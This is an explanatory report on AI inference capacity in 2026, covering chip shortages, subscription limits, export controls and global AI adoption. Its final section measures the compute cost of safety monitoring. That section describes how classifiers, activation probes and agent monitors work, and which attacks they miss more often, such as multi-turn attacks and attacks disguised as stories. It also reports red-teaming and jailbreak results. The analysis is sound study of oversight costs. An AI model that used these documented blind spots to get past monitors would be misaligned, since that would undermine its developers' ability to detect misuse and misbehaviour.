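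SpaceX could spare the chips because it had moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2, as Elon Musk explained in a post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. So in March, the chips Anthropic's customers needed already existed, but another company held them.

OpenClaw users got less relief. In mid-May, Anthropic let subscribers use outside tools again, but through a separate monthly credit rather than their normal allowance. Anthropic still metered the heaviest kind of use even though it now had more chips, which suggests that the April change was about pricing as well as capacity.

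### Claude Fable 5: capacity, law and competition

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. API customers had full access from the first day, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Subscriptions were to include the model for two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay by the token. Anthropic expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", and said it would restore the model to subscriptions when it had enough capacity.

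Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers found a way around some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to keep foreign nationals from using the model but could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The model came back on July 1, and Anthropic changed the terms again later that month.

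| From | Max plans and premium Team seats | Pro plans and standard Team seats |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Included | Included |
| June 12 | Suspended | Suspended |
| July 1 | Up to half of the weekly limit | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| July 20 | Up to half of the weekly limit | Payment by the token, after a one-time $100 credit |

The suspension in June had nothing to do with chips, so those days without access are not evidence of a shortage. The rest of the episode is harder to classify. Anthropic limited subscribers but not API customers, which it might have done because its main concern was flat fees or because it was short of chips and wanted them to go to the customers who paid the most per token.

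The July 20 change reversed Anthropic's plan to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that demand had been higher than expected and that it widened access as new capacity came online. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, gives more weight to competition, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol and people paying $100 or $200 a month would not accept a plan without Anthropic's best model. Sol performed about as well as Fable 5 at a third of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*.

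A rival's release does not give Anthropic any more chips. If competition forced the change, Anthropic either had chips it could have offered subscribers earlier or took chips from another use. Willison wondered whether it would have to cut back on training. The new model may also have drawn some users away from Claude, which would have freed capacity. Since more chips and stronger competition came at about the same time, the July change can't show which mattered more.

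As of late November, subscribers to the $20 Pro plan still had to pay by the token for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Yet Parekh reports that Anthropic returned some of its rented chips to SpaceX that month. Anthropic would have had a use for them if a lack of chips were the only thing keeping Fable off the Pro plan. Pricing seems a better explanation, though the returned chips may have been unsuitable for such a large model.

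The $20 monthly fee for Pro would cover little use of Fable by agents. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, a typical request had 88,000 input tokens, about 95% of them cached, and 413 output tokens. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price, as it has on other Claude models, such a request costs about 15 cents. The Pro fee would then cover roughly 135 requests and the $100 credit fewer than 700, while a coding agent can send thousands. Anthropic would therefore have reason to keep an expensive model off its cheapest plan even if it had idle chips.

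### The late-summer changes to coding limits

In late August, OpenAI restored a five-hour cap for Plus subscribers using Codex and a related product, Work, after removing it earlier in the summer. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a collection of user complaints, quotes a subscriber who hit the cap in the middle of a project and felt forced to upgrade. The cap could be meant to limit bursts of use or to sell more expensive plans. OpenAI restored it only days before launching a large new model, when a company might want to keep some capacity free, but the timing is circumstantial evidence at best.

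At about the same time, Anthropic announced that Claude Code's standard weekly limits would permanently rise by 25% on September 14, when the temporary 50% increase from May would end. Someone with a standard allowance of 100 units would go from 150 to 125, a cut that Anthropic put at 17% in its announcement (quoted in Reece, 2026). Anthropic had extended the temporary increase four times, according to Notebookcheck, so subscribers had come to see it as normal.

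The same change is a 25% increase when measured from before the promotion. Anthropic was promising subscribers more in September than in April, so the change is little evidence that its shortage was getting worse. It may have found in the meantime that it could not sustain 50% more, or it may have intended the extra allowance from the start as a temporary way to keep customers while OpenAI was trying to win them over.

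Percentages like these are also a poor guide to how many tokens a subscriber gets. Fable models use up the allowance faster than other Claude models, so a subscriber who switches to one gets fewer tokens from the same limit. Subscribers can't plan around an allowance that changes without warning. One user quoted by The AI Downside had saved up most of a week's usage when the company reset the meter early, which made the saving pointless.

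### GPT-6 Astra and restrictions for safety

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. It was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. OpenAI (2026) warned that the model could find previously unknown security flaws if given the right tools. The early release was meant to let businesses fix their vulnerabilities first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

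The release looks much more like a safety measure than a response to a shortage. Access at first depended on who the customer was, and other customers could not get it by paying more. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as planning to open the model within days to API customers and to ChatGPT's Plus ($20), Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. By contrast, when OpenAI was short of chips for GPT-4.5, it gave $200 subscribers access first and made $20 subscribers wait. By the end of September, OpenAI's safety page for Astra also covered "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A company struggling to serve a model would be unlikely to build such a demanding product on it within a month.

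GPT-4.5 reached Plus subscribers after about a week. That delay alone would not show whether OpenAI was short of capacity. It is consistent with the company preparing more servers, and starting with a small group would have eased the load on the first day. But OpenAI could have justified admitting customers in the same order without a shortage.

Anthropic's decision in April to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security partners is harder to interpret. The model cost more than twice as much per token as Fable 5 later did, so limited capacity was a good reason to keep the group small, but so was safety. The White House reportedly opposed wider access because it feared cyberattacks and worried that more users would interfere with the government's own use. That account comes third-hand through Claw Times, which cites The Verge's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

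Its successor, Mythos 5, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 and has the same price, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to all API customers and restricted Mythos 5 to approved organisations. A token from either takes about the same computing power, so a shortage of chips cannot explain the difference in access.

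## Who goes without when inference capacity is short

Large customers secure scarce inference capacity with long contracts, and other businesses buy what remains by the token. Individual subscribers get usage caps and smaller models, while start-ups and academics who want to rent chips themselves may find none available. But more than four fifths of the world's working-age people don't use generative AI at all, and most of them face obstacles other than a shortage of capacity.

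### Long contracts come first

SemiAnalysis, whose staff help AI developers find chips to rent, divides the rental market by contract length. The big AI developers dominate contracts of four or five years, often for 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough to run about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Smaller developers and start-ups mostly sign for one to three years. The chips available to rent by the hour are often just those left over from these longer contracts.

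Companies that rent out chips have good reasons to prefer long contracts. They can borrow against five years of payments from a creditworthy customer, and one large deal takes less work to sell than dozens of small ones. A start-up may therefore lose out even if it offers the same price per hour. Providers also rarely change their hourly prices, so in a shortage, customers who rent by the hour often find no chips available.

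By March 2026, hourly capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and customers had booked everything due to come online before August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. The big developers worsened the shortage by renewing contracts on older chips that would otherwise have gone back on the market.

Even start-ups that found chips had to commit more money. In April, Tunguz (2026) reported that the cloud company CoreWeave had raised prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. At $2.35 an hour each, the March rate for a one-year contract, 64 H100s cost $1.3 million a year, so a three-year minimum would raise the smallest commitment for them to about $4 million. Start-ups that signed such contracts also took the risk that rents or their own needs would fall. Rents fell in November, and some companies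 now have servers they don't need.

Academic researchers depend on the same few cloud companies, and in most countries they have to send their data abroad to train a model, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Researchers who only need a model's answers can pay by the token, but that doesn't help those who want to inspect or change the model's parameters.

Businesses that want tokens instead of chips can also reserve capacity. In May, OpenAI introduced Guaranteed Capacity, which lets customers commit for one, two or three years and gives larger discounts for longer commitments (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI sells these commitments only until the capacity set aside for them runs out, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'*. Altman said he expected capacity to stay short as models improved (Chowdhry, 2026, *OpenAI*).

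OpenAI has reason to discount scarce capacity, because it has long contracts of its own to pay for and predictable revenue makes it easier to build data centres. Until those data centres open, any capacity it guarantees to one customer is unavailable to the others.

More companies are also paying by usage. The number of customers using Microsoft's Copilot with usage-based billing grew by more than 75% between July and September, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). These customers can keep an agent running for as long as they can afford it, whereas someone on a $20 plan has to stop at the cap. Money doesn't always buy access to the newest models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to only about forty organisations, according to Tunguz.

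### Why open-weight models don't remove the limit

Anyone can download Kimi K2.6 for free, but running it takes expensive hardware because its 500 gigabytes of weights have to fit in fast memory. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least seven, and an operator would normally rent a server with eight. With the largest consumer graphics cards, which have 32 gigabytes each, it would need 16.

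An operator with few users also wastes most of the hardware's capacity. In Epoch AI's simplified model, a GB200 rack serving ten people at a time, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, takes 0.87 seconds to write all ten answers and spends nearly all of that time loading weights. It produces about 11,500 tokens per second, under 2% of the 667,000 it could produce with 869 users, so each token costs almost 60 times as much.

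This calculation assumes that the rack loads the whole model at every step. Kimi K2.6 actually sends each token to only 8 of the 384 experts in a layer, so ten users would need about a fifth of them if the choices were random. But real racks fall well short of their advertised speed. With both adjustments, using Epoch AI's measured efficiencies, the ten users together get about 1,800 tokens per second, less than 0.5% of the rack's realistic maximum of 400,000.

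The table converts these speeds into costs, using the rent of $4.08 an hour that Tunguz reported for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and $2.35 an hour for an H100. The last row applies the same adjustments to a server with eight H100s.

| Hardware and users | Output tokens per second | Rent per hour | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack, full | 400,000 | $294 | $0.20 |
| GB200 rack, ten users | 1,800 | $294 | $45 |
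| Eight H100s, ten users | 560 | $19 | $9 |

A small operator would therefore choose a smaller server or a hosted service, which keeps its chips busy by serving many customers. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, or roughly $12 once the input for an agent's work is included. The H100 server is cheaper than that if ten people keep it busy day and night. If they use it 40 hours a week, its tokens cost about $39 per million, or perhaps $13 with the best speculative decoding.

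Hosted services need chips too, so a shortage eventually reaches their customers. Open-weight models still protect users from the decisions of a single developer, because several companies can host the same model and compete on price. In return, users give up some quality. Bogaart and colleagues reported that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

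### Where the chips are

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The rest of the world, with nearly four fifths of the population, has about 18%. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

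Researchers at the University of Oxford mapped where nine large cloud companies rent AI chips to the public. They found such chips in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to inference, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only South American country with them, and South Africa the only African one. The European Union had 27 of the 132 sites. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that European companies ran only six sites worldwide, compared with 87 for American companies and 39 for Chinese ones. Non-European companies must therefore have run at least 21 of the EU's 27 sites.

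The Oxford researchers used the cloud companies' websites, which show where each type of chip is available but not how many there are. A site with a few dozen chips therefore counts as much as one with 100,000. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes the lack of chip counts as the method's main limitation.

People can use chips in another country, however. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the location of a large cluster doesn't determine who uses it, since many are available remotely. A chat request is usually a small amount of text, so a data centre in Virginia can answer one from Nairobi almost as easily as one from New York. Distance matters more when a task needs an instant response or the law forbids sending data abroad.

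The location of chips also affects who can control AI. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, examines the idea that governments can regulate AI through the chips on their territory. A country with no chips on its territory has less of this power, even if its citizens can use AI freely.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft uses data from its own platforms to estimate how many people aged 15 to 64 in each country have used a generative AI product in a given period. The first two rows below come from Microsoft (2026), the third from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the fourth from a Chinese summary of the next report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North is broadly the world's richer countries and the Global South the poorer ones.

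| Period | World | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% |

A country doesn't need many chips of its own for its people to use AI. The United States has most of the world's computing power for AI, but in the first quarter it ranked 21st in AI use, at 31.3%. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4% and Norway with 48.6%.

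People kept taking up AI during the chip shortage of early 2026. The share of people worldwide who use AI rose by 2.5 percentage points from the second half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, about twice the rise between the two halves of 2025. Microsoft emphasises the widening gap between the Global North and Global South, which grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. In relative terms, though, the gap hardly changed, because the share of users grew by about a quarter in both.

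These figures count anyone who used AI at all, so someone who asked one question counts as much as someone who runs agents all day. A shortage that made people use AI less without stopping would not change the figures. Coverage is also weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

### Electricity, skills, language and trust

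Microsoft attributes the gap in AI use between North and South to electricity, internet access and digital skills. About 66% of people in the South use the internet, compared with 90% in the North. Dividing AI users by internet users gives 23% in the South and 31% in the North, which reduces the ratio between them from 1.8 to 1.3. This is only suggestive, because Microsoft already uses internet access to estimate how many people use AI. Still, more inference capacity would not help people who are offline.

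Language also affects who uses AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. In Japan, use rose after models got better at Japanese. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered about 50% of questions correctly on a standard test in Japanese, against 70% in English. GPT-4o scored 80% in Japanese and 89% in English, and on a harder test GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. AI use in Japan then rose by 3.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice the world's increase. New government policies took effect in the same period, so the models' better Japanese may not explain all of the rise.

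Wide use takes more than trust. Microsoft cites surveys that found strongly positive attitudes towards AI in Thailand, where the share of users grew by 36% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. But that share reached only 13.4% in the second quarter, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

Microsoft does not list inference capacity among the obstacles for individuals, but companies that already use AI complain about it. In the Futurum survey, most companies using Claude said limits had slowed or blocked their work. The survey can't show what keeps other companies from using AI, or whether the users would have ranked capacity above staff skills or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems.

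Demand also varies greatly between companies. In a single week in the spring, SemiAnalysis, a fairly small firm, used billions of tokens at about $5 per million, for a total of at least $10,000. It believes many of America's largest companies still see coding agents as a curiosity. Extra capacity would help SemiAnalysis immediately, but those companies would first have to find work for the agents.

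### When the law closes access

Governments can cut off access to a model even when there are enough chips to run it. A letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone on June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm describes applying export controls to models, and to access to them, as unprecedented. Anthropic was also on a Pentagon blacklist at the time, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

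Large American organisations got access back first. In late June, the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The department ended the controls for everyone on June 30, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The restrictions had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

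A foreign company that had built its product on Fable 5 could not have avoided the order's effects by paying more. The order would not have affected the company if it had used an open-weight model on chips in its own country. That is a reason to prefer such a model even when it costs more to run or performs slightly worse.

### How much everyday users lose

Epoch AI thinks everyday users may lose little in a shortage. If tokens from large models become expensive, people can switch to smaller models, which soon match the previous year's best models. Companies would then use the largest models for work such as coding, where better results justify the price.

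Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, performs about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger. At 4 bits per parameter, OLMo's weights take up 16 gigabytes, so it can run on a single good graphics card at home.

Everyday questions also use few tokens compared with what the world's chips can produce. Epoch AI calculates that the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, running a trillion-parameter model with short inputs, could produce 7 million output tokens a month for every person on Earth. That is more than 200 answers a day of 1,000 tokens each. Even if research took most of the chips, plenty of capacity would be left for people who use AI to draft letters or plan a trip.

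The argument is weakest for long agent tasks. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the same racks could give each person only 150,000 output tokens a month. That is enough for about 360 steps of the length SemiAnalysis recorded in its coding sessions. Caching could raise that number several-fold, but a coding agent can take thousands of steps on one project. Switching to a smaller model saves less here, because the chips still have to store and reread a long history for every user.

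Small differences in quality also matter more over many steps. If a single mistake ruins a task of 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 13%. Agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the real difference may be smaller. But a small model that matches last year's best model on short test questions may still do much worse than that model on tasks that take a day. The users with the most to lose are individual developers and small firms that need the best models for long tasks but can't afford to pay by the token.

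## Measuring the share of inference spent on safety monitoring

AI developers also use inference capacity to check requests and answers for danger, and when every chip is busy, those checks displace work for users. According to published figures, the checks use from about 1% to nearly a quarter as much compute as producing the answers. The figures differ so much mainly because companies check in different ways, and partly because they count the compute differently.

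### What the checks consist of

The most direct check is a classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. After each token the served model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained on examples another model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Each classifier uses all its own parameters to process every token it reads.

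An activation probe avoids that second reading. As the served model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The served model itself needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of a percent to its computation.

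Training a probe to work while the answer is still being written is harder than running it. Each training example has one label for the whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin with harmless text. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe isn't penalized for treating the opening as harmless. The method also averages scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't block a harmless answer. In use, the probe only has to update a running average at each token.

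Reasoning models can judge cases that are too difficult for a simple score. OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, reads a written policy together with the content and reasons in text before reaching a verdict. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this lets the company change a policy without retraining, but the tool uses compute both to read and to write. OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first in areas such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner reviews the content they flag, sometimes without making the user wait.

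Agents need checks on what they do as well as on what they write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an added monitor that inspects the model's reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes if it detects severe misbehaviour. The company also looks for misuse offline. Reviewing an agent's record later can take as much computation as checking it live, but the review can wait until night, when it displaces fewer users.

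### Overhead and share of the total

Monitoring overhead is the compute spent on checking divided by the compute spent on producing the outputs. OpenAI instead published checking as a share of the total, which gives a lower number for the same system. The two convert as follows:

share of total = overhead ÷ (1 + overhead)

overhead = share of total ÷ (1 − share of total)

Anthropic's first classifiers had an overhead of 23.7%, which is 19% of total compute. OpenAI's highest published share is 16% of the total, which is an overhead of 19%. Measured as shares of the total, the two differ by about 3 percentage points, less than the gap between 23.7% and 16%. The share of the total is more useful for users because it is the fraction of answers that a full data centre can't serve because of monitoring.

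### From 23.7% to about 1% at Anthropic

The 23.7% figure is for classifiers that Anthropic built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and trained to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests with attacks that the classifiers had not seen, the model refused over 95% of attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The refusal rate on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about four more refusals per thousand requests.

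The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype, which was built from the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused many more harmless requests. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions, and found none. The 23.7% figure therefore doesn't measure the extra inference needed for that level of protection.

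Cunningham and colleagues then changed the design in three steps. First, they replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless without the question. This increased the compute used by half. Next, they had a classifier that used less compute screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to the better one. Finally, they replaced the screening classifier with a probe.

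The table gives their results. The overhead column shows their relative compute multiplied by 23.7%, which assumes that their rebuilt version of the first system used as much compute as the original.

| System | Relative cost | Implied overhead | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 23.7% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
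| One exchange classifier | 150% | 36% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 7% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The last overhead agrees with the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Most of the saving follows from a simple formula:

cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

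If running the second-stage classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small first-stage classifier took about a third of a unit and escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage, for a total of 0.43 units. Using the probe as the first stage instead took almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, for a total of 0.055 units, about one-eighth as much.

The low overhead therefore depends on the probe escalating only a small share of traffic. If it escalated 20%, the overhead would be 3% to 4%. That could happen at a service used by many biologists, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

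The evidence that the last system uses less compute is stronger than the evidence that it protects better. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers did find four universal jailbreaks for the first system and none for the last, which also suggests better protection. But the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the systems guarded different Claude models.

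Anthropic's announcement reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop came before the new design, since the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of live requests. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its 0.05% rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and counts every refusal, including any that were justified.

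Anthropic calculated the 1% overhead for a different model, Claude Opus 4.0. Overhead depends on the served model as much as on the monitor. If the same classifier escalated the same share of traffic while monitoring a model that used a fifth as much compute per token, its overhead would be about 5%.

### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on a harder problem, telling requests for help with cyberattacks from ordinary security work. It compared probes on the inputs of Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini models instructed to judge the same prompts. The probes cost over 10,000 times less. The table compares the probe selected for further tests with Flash as the judge.

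| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary very long prompts wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26% | 14% |
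| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 42% | 21% |

The probe did about as well as Flash on simple attacks but missed twice as many attacks of the last two kinds as Flash did. If a company's traffic resembled the test set, refusing every prompt the probe flagged would turn away 7 in every 1,000 ordinary coding requests, compared with 0.5 in every 1,000 live requests for Anthropic's final system.

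The probe's design greatly affected how many attacks it caught, at almost no extra running cost. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because a few harmful tokens barely changed the average. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training a probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training cost 22 times as much.

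As at Anthropic, combining a probe with a language model worked better than either alone. Letting the probe decide clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave the fewest errors, although the uncertainty was wide. A combination could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring with a comparably capable model could double the cost of serving. A fiftieth of that 100% overhead is 2%, the same order of magnitude as Anthropic's figure. This conversion is rough because their costs are relative to a language-model monitor, not to Gemini's serving compute.

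Google has drawn on these findings to deploy probes in production on Gemini. The tests cover only what users send, so they don't measure how much compute it would take to check Gemini's answers as well.

### OpenAI's 16%

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the share of total compute going to safety reasoning had "ranged as high as 16%" in some recent launches. This is a maximum, not an average. OpenAI said it often starts a launch with strict policies and a relatively large amount of compute for checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks, so the share may well be lower a few months later.

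OpenAI did not define "total compute" or name the launches, but it probably meant the compute for running the new product. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research that year, so 16% of all its compute would have been nearly a third of its inference compute. That is hard to believe for a tool that reviews only selected content in many areas. The 16% figure covers only safety reasoning, so the small classifiers that choose what to review would add to it.

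OpenAI also did not publish a detection rate for those launches. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives Safety Reasoner's scores on two sets of test messages as 82.8% and 81.3%. These F1 scores combine the share of harmful messages that a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A free version with 20 billion parameters scored 82.9% and 79.9%, so a much larger budget might not have improved accuracy much on these tests. However, the tests consist of general moderation cases, so they provide little evidence about detecting rare and dangerous requests in biology. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy.

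### Working out the cost of one request

The token-supply model from Epoch AI gives an independent check on these figures. Take a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, on a GB200 rack with enough users to keep its arithmetic units busy. Each such request takes 1 ms of the rack's time to read and 0.5 ms to write, or 1.5 ms in all. Now suppose that a second copy of the model reads the whole exchange and gives a one-word verdict. Reading 9,000 tokens takes about 1.125 ms:

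overhead = 1.125 ÷ 1.5 = 75%

A monitor a tenth the size takes about 0.11 ms, an overhead of 7% to 8%. Following Epoch AI's own steps gives 0.3 ms for writing, which makes the overhead 87% for the full-size monitor and 9% for the smaller one.

By this arithmetic, a monitor that reads everything once and is about a third the size of the served model would produce roughly Anthropic's original 23.7%. If a full-size monitor also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, it would take another 0.5 ms and the overhead would reach 108%, the doubling that Kramár and colleagues warn of.

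Monitoring affects users much less when the rack is not full. With 100 users, a cycle takes 919 ms, and the arithmetic units are busy for only 150 ms of it. Rereading all 100 exchanges would take another 113 ms of arithmetic, which fits into the idle time. If the monitor used the same weights as the served model, users would hardly notice it. Monitoring therefore affects users most at peak hours, when companies are already limiting use.

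Small monitors can also use more energy than a count of operations suggests. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a model with 1.7 billion parameters on an Nvidia B300. Writing a token took 994 millijoules with one user and 347 with sixteen, and either way less than 1% of the energy went to arithmetic. The rest went mostly to moving data and to general-purpose software and circuitry. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work at Exstill, a start-up designing a chip for small models, so they have an interest in making ordinary chips look wasteful. Their measurements cover only writing. A classifier that reads a long text in parallel uses a chip much more efficiently, but a small monitor that reasons in words would be similarly inefficient unless the operator batched many checks together.

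### Why rereading an agent's record costs so much

A monitor that judges each of an agent's steps in context needs to know what came before. If each step adds s tokens to the record and the monitor rereads all of it after each of n steps, it reads

s + 2s + … + ns = s × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 tokens

At 1,000 tokens per step, a 100-step task leaves a record of 100,000 tokens, but a monitor that rereads the whole record after each step reads 5.05 million tokens in total. Doubling the task to 200 steps roughly quadruples the monitor's total, to 20.1 million.

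The agent itself avoids this repeated processing if the operator keeps its KV cache, because it then processes each token only once. The monitoring overhead becomes very large if the agent has a cache and the monitor doesn't. The table shows the 100-step task, counting only the work of passing tokens through each model's weights.

| How the monitor reads the record | Tokens processed | Overhead, monitor of equal size | Overhead, monitor a tenth the size |
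|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 100,000 | 100% | 10% |
| After every step, with a cache | 100,000 | 100% | 10% |
| After every tenth step, without a cache | 550,000 | 550% | 55% |
| After every step, without a cache | 5,050,000 | 5,050% | 505% |

The uncached cases need even more compute once attention is included. The attention work in one reading grows with the square of the record's length, so the total over all the rereadings grows with the cube of the number of steps.

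In real coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, caching left the agent's model only about 4,800 tokens to process for a typical request. A monitor without a cache would process more than 88,000, or 18 times as many, so even a monitor a tenth the size of the agent's model would use more compute than it does.

Caching saves computation even within a single answer. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks the answer in batches of tokens while the model is still writing. If it checked every 50 tokens, a 1,000-token answer to an 8,000-token prompt would need 20 checks. Without a cache, the classifier would reprocess the prompt and the answer so far at each check, for a total of 170,500 tokens instead of 9,000. Cunningham and colleagues credit caching with making continuous checking practical.

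A monitor's cache takes up memory that agents' caches could use, and a monitor of the same design as the agent's model would need a cache as large as the agent's. If the monitor is the same model, it could reuse the agent's cache, provided that its instructions come after the record. A probe needs neither a second reading of the record nor a second cache, so its resource use grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

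### What companies leave out

OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says comes at "significant compute cost". The overview doesn't give a number, identify the model that does the monitoring, or explain how much of the record that model rereads at each step. In the table for the 100-step task, the same small monitor could add 10% or 505%, depending on how much it rereads.

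OpenAI applies similar monitoring to its own staff's use of Astra with tools. This adds to the compute used for research, so a figure based only on customer traffic would exclude it. A company that counts only the checks that run while the user waits could also leave out offline detection.

The published figures also cover different dangers. Anthropic's second-generation classifiers screen for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google's probes screen for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's Safety Reasoner reviews subjects from self-harm to generated video. Monitoring for more kinds of harm usually takes more compute, because each added probe uses almost none itself but sends more cases to the second stage, which uses much more.

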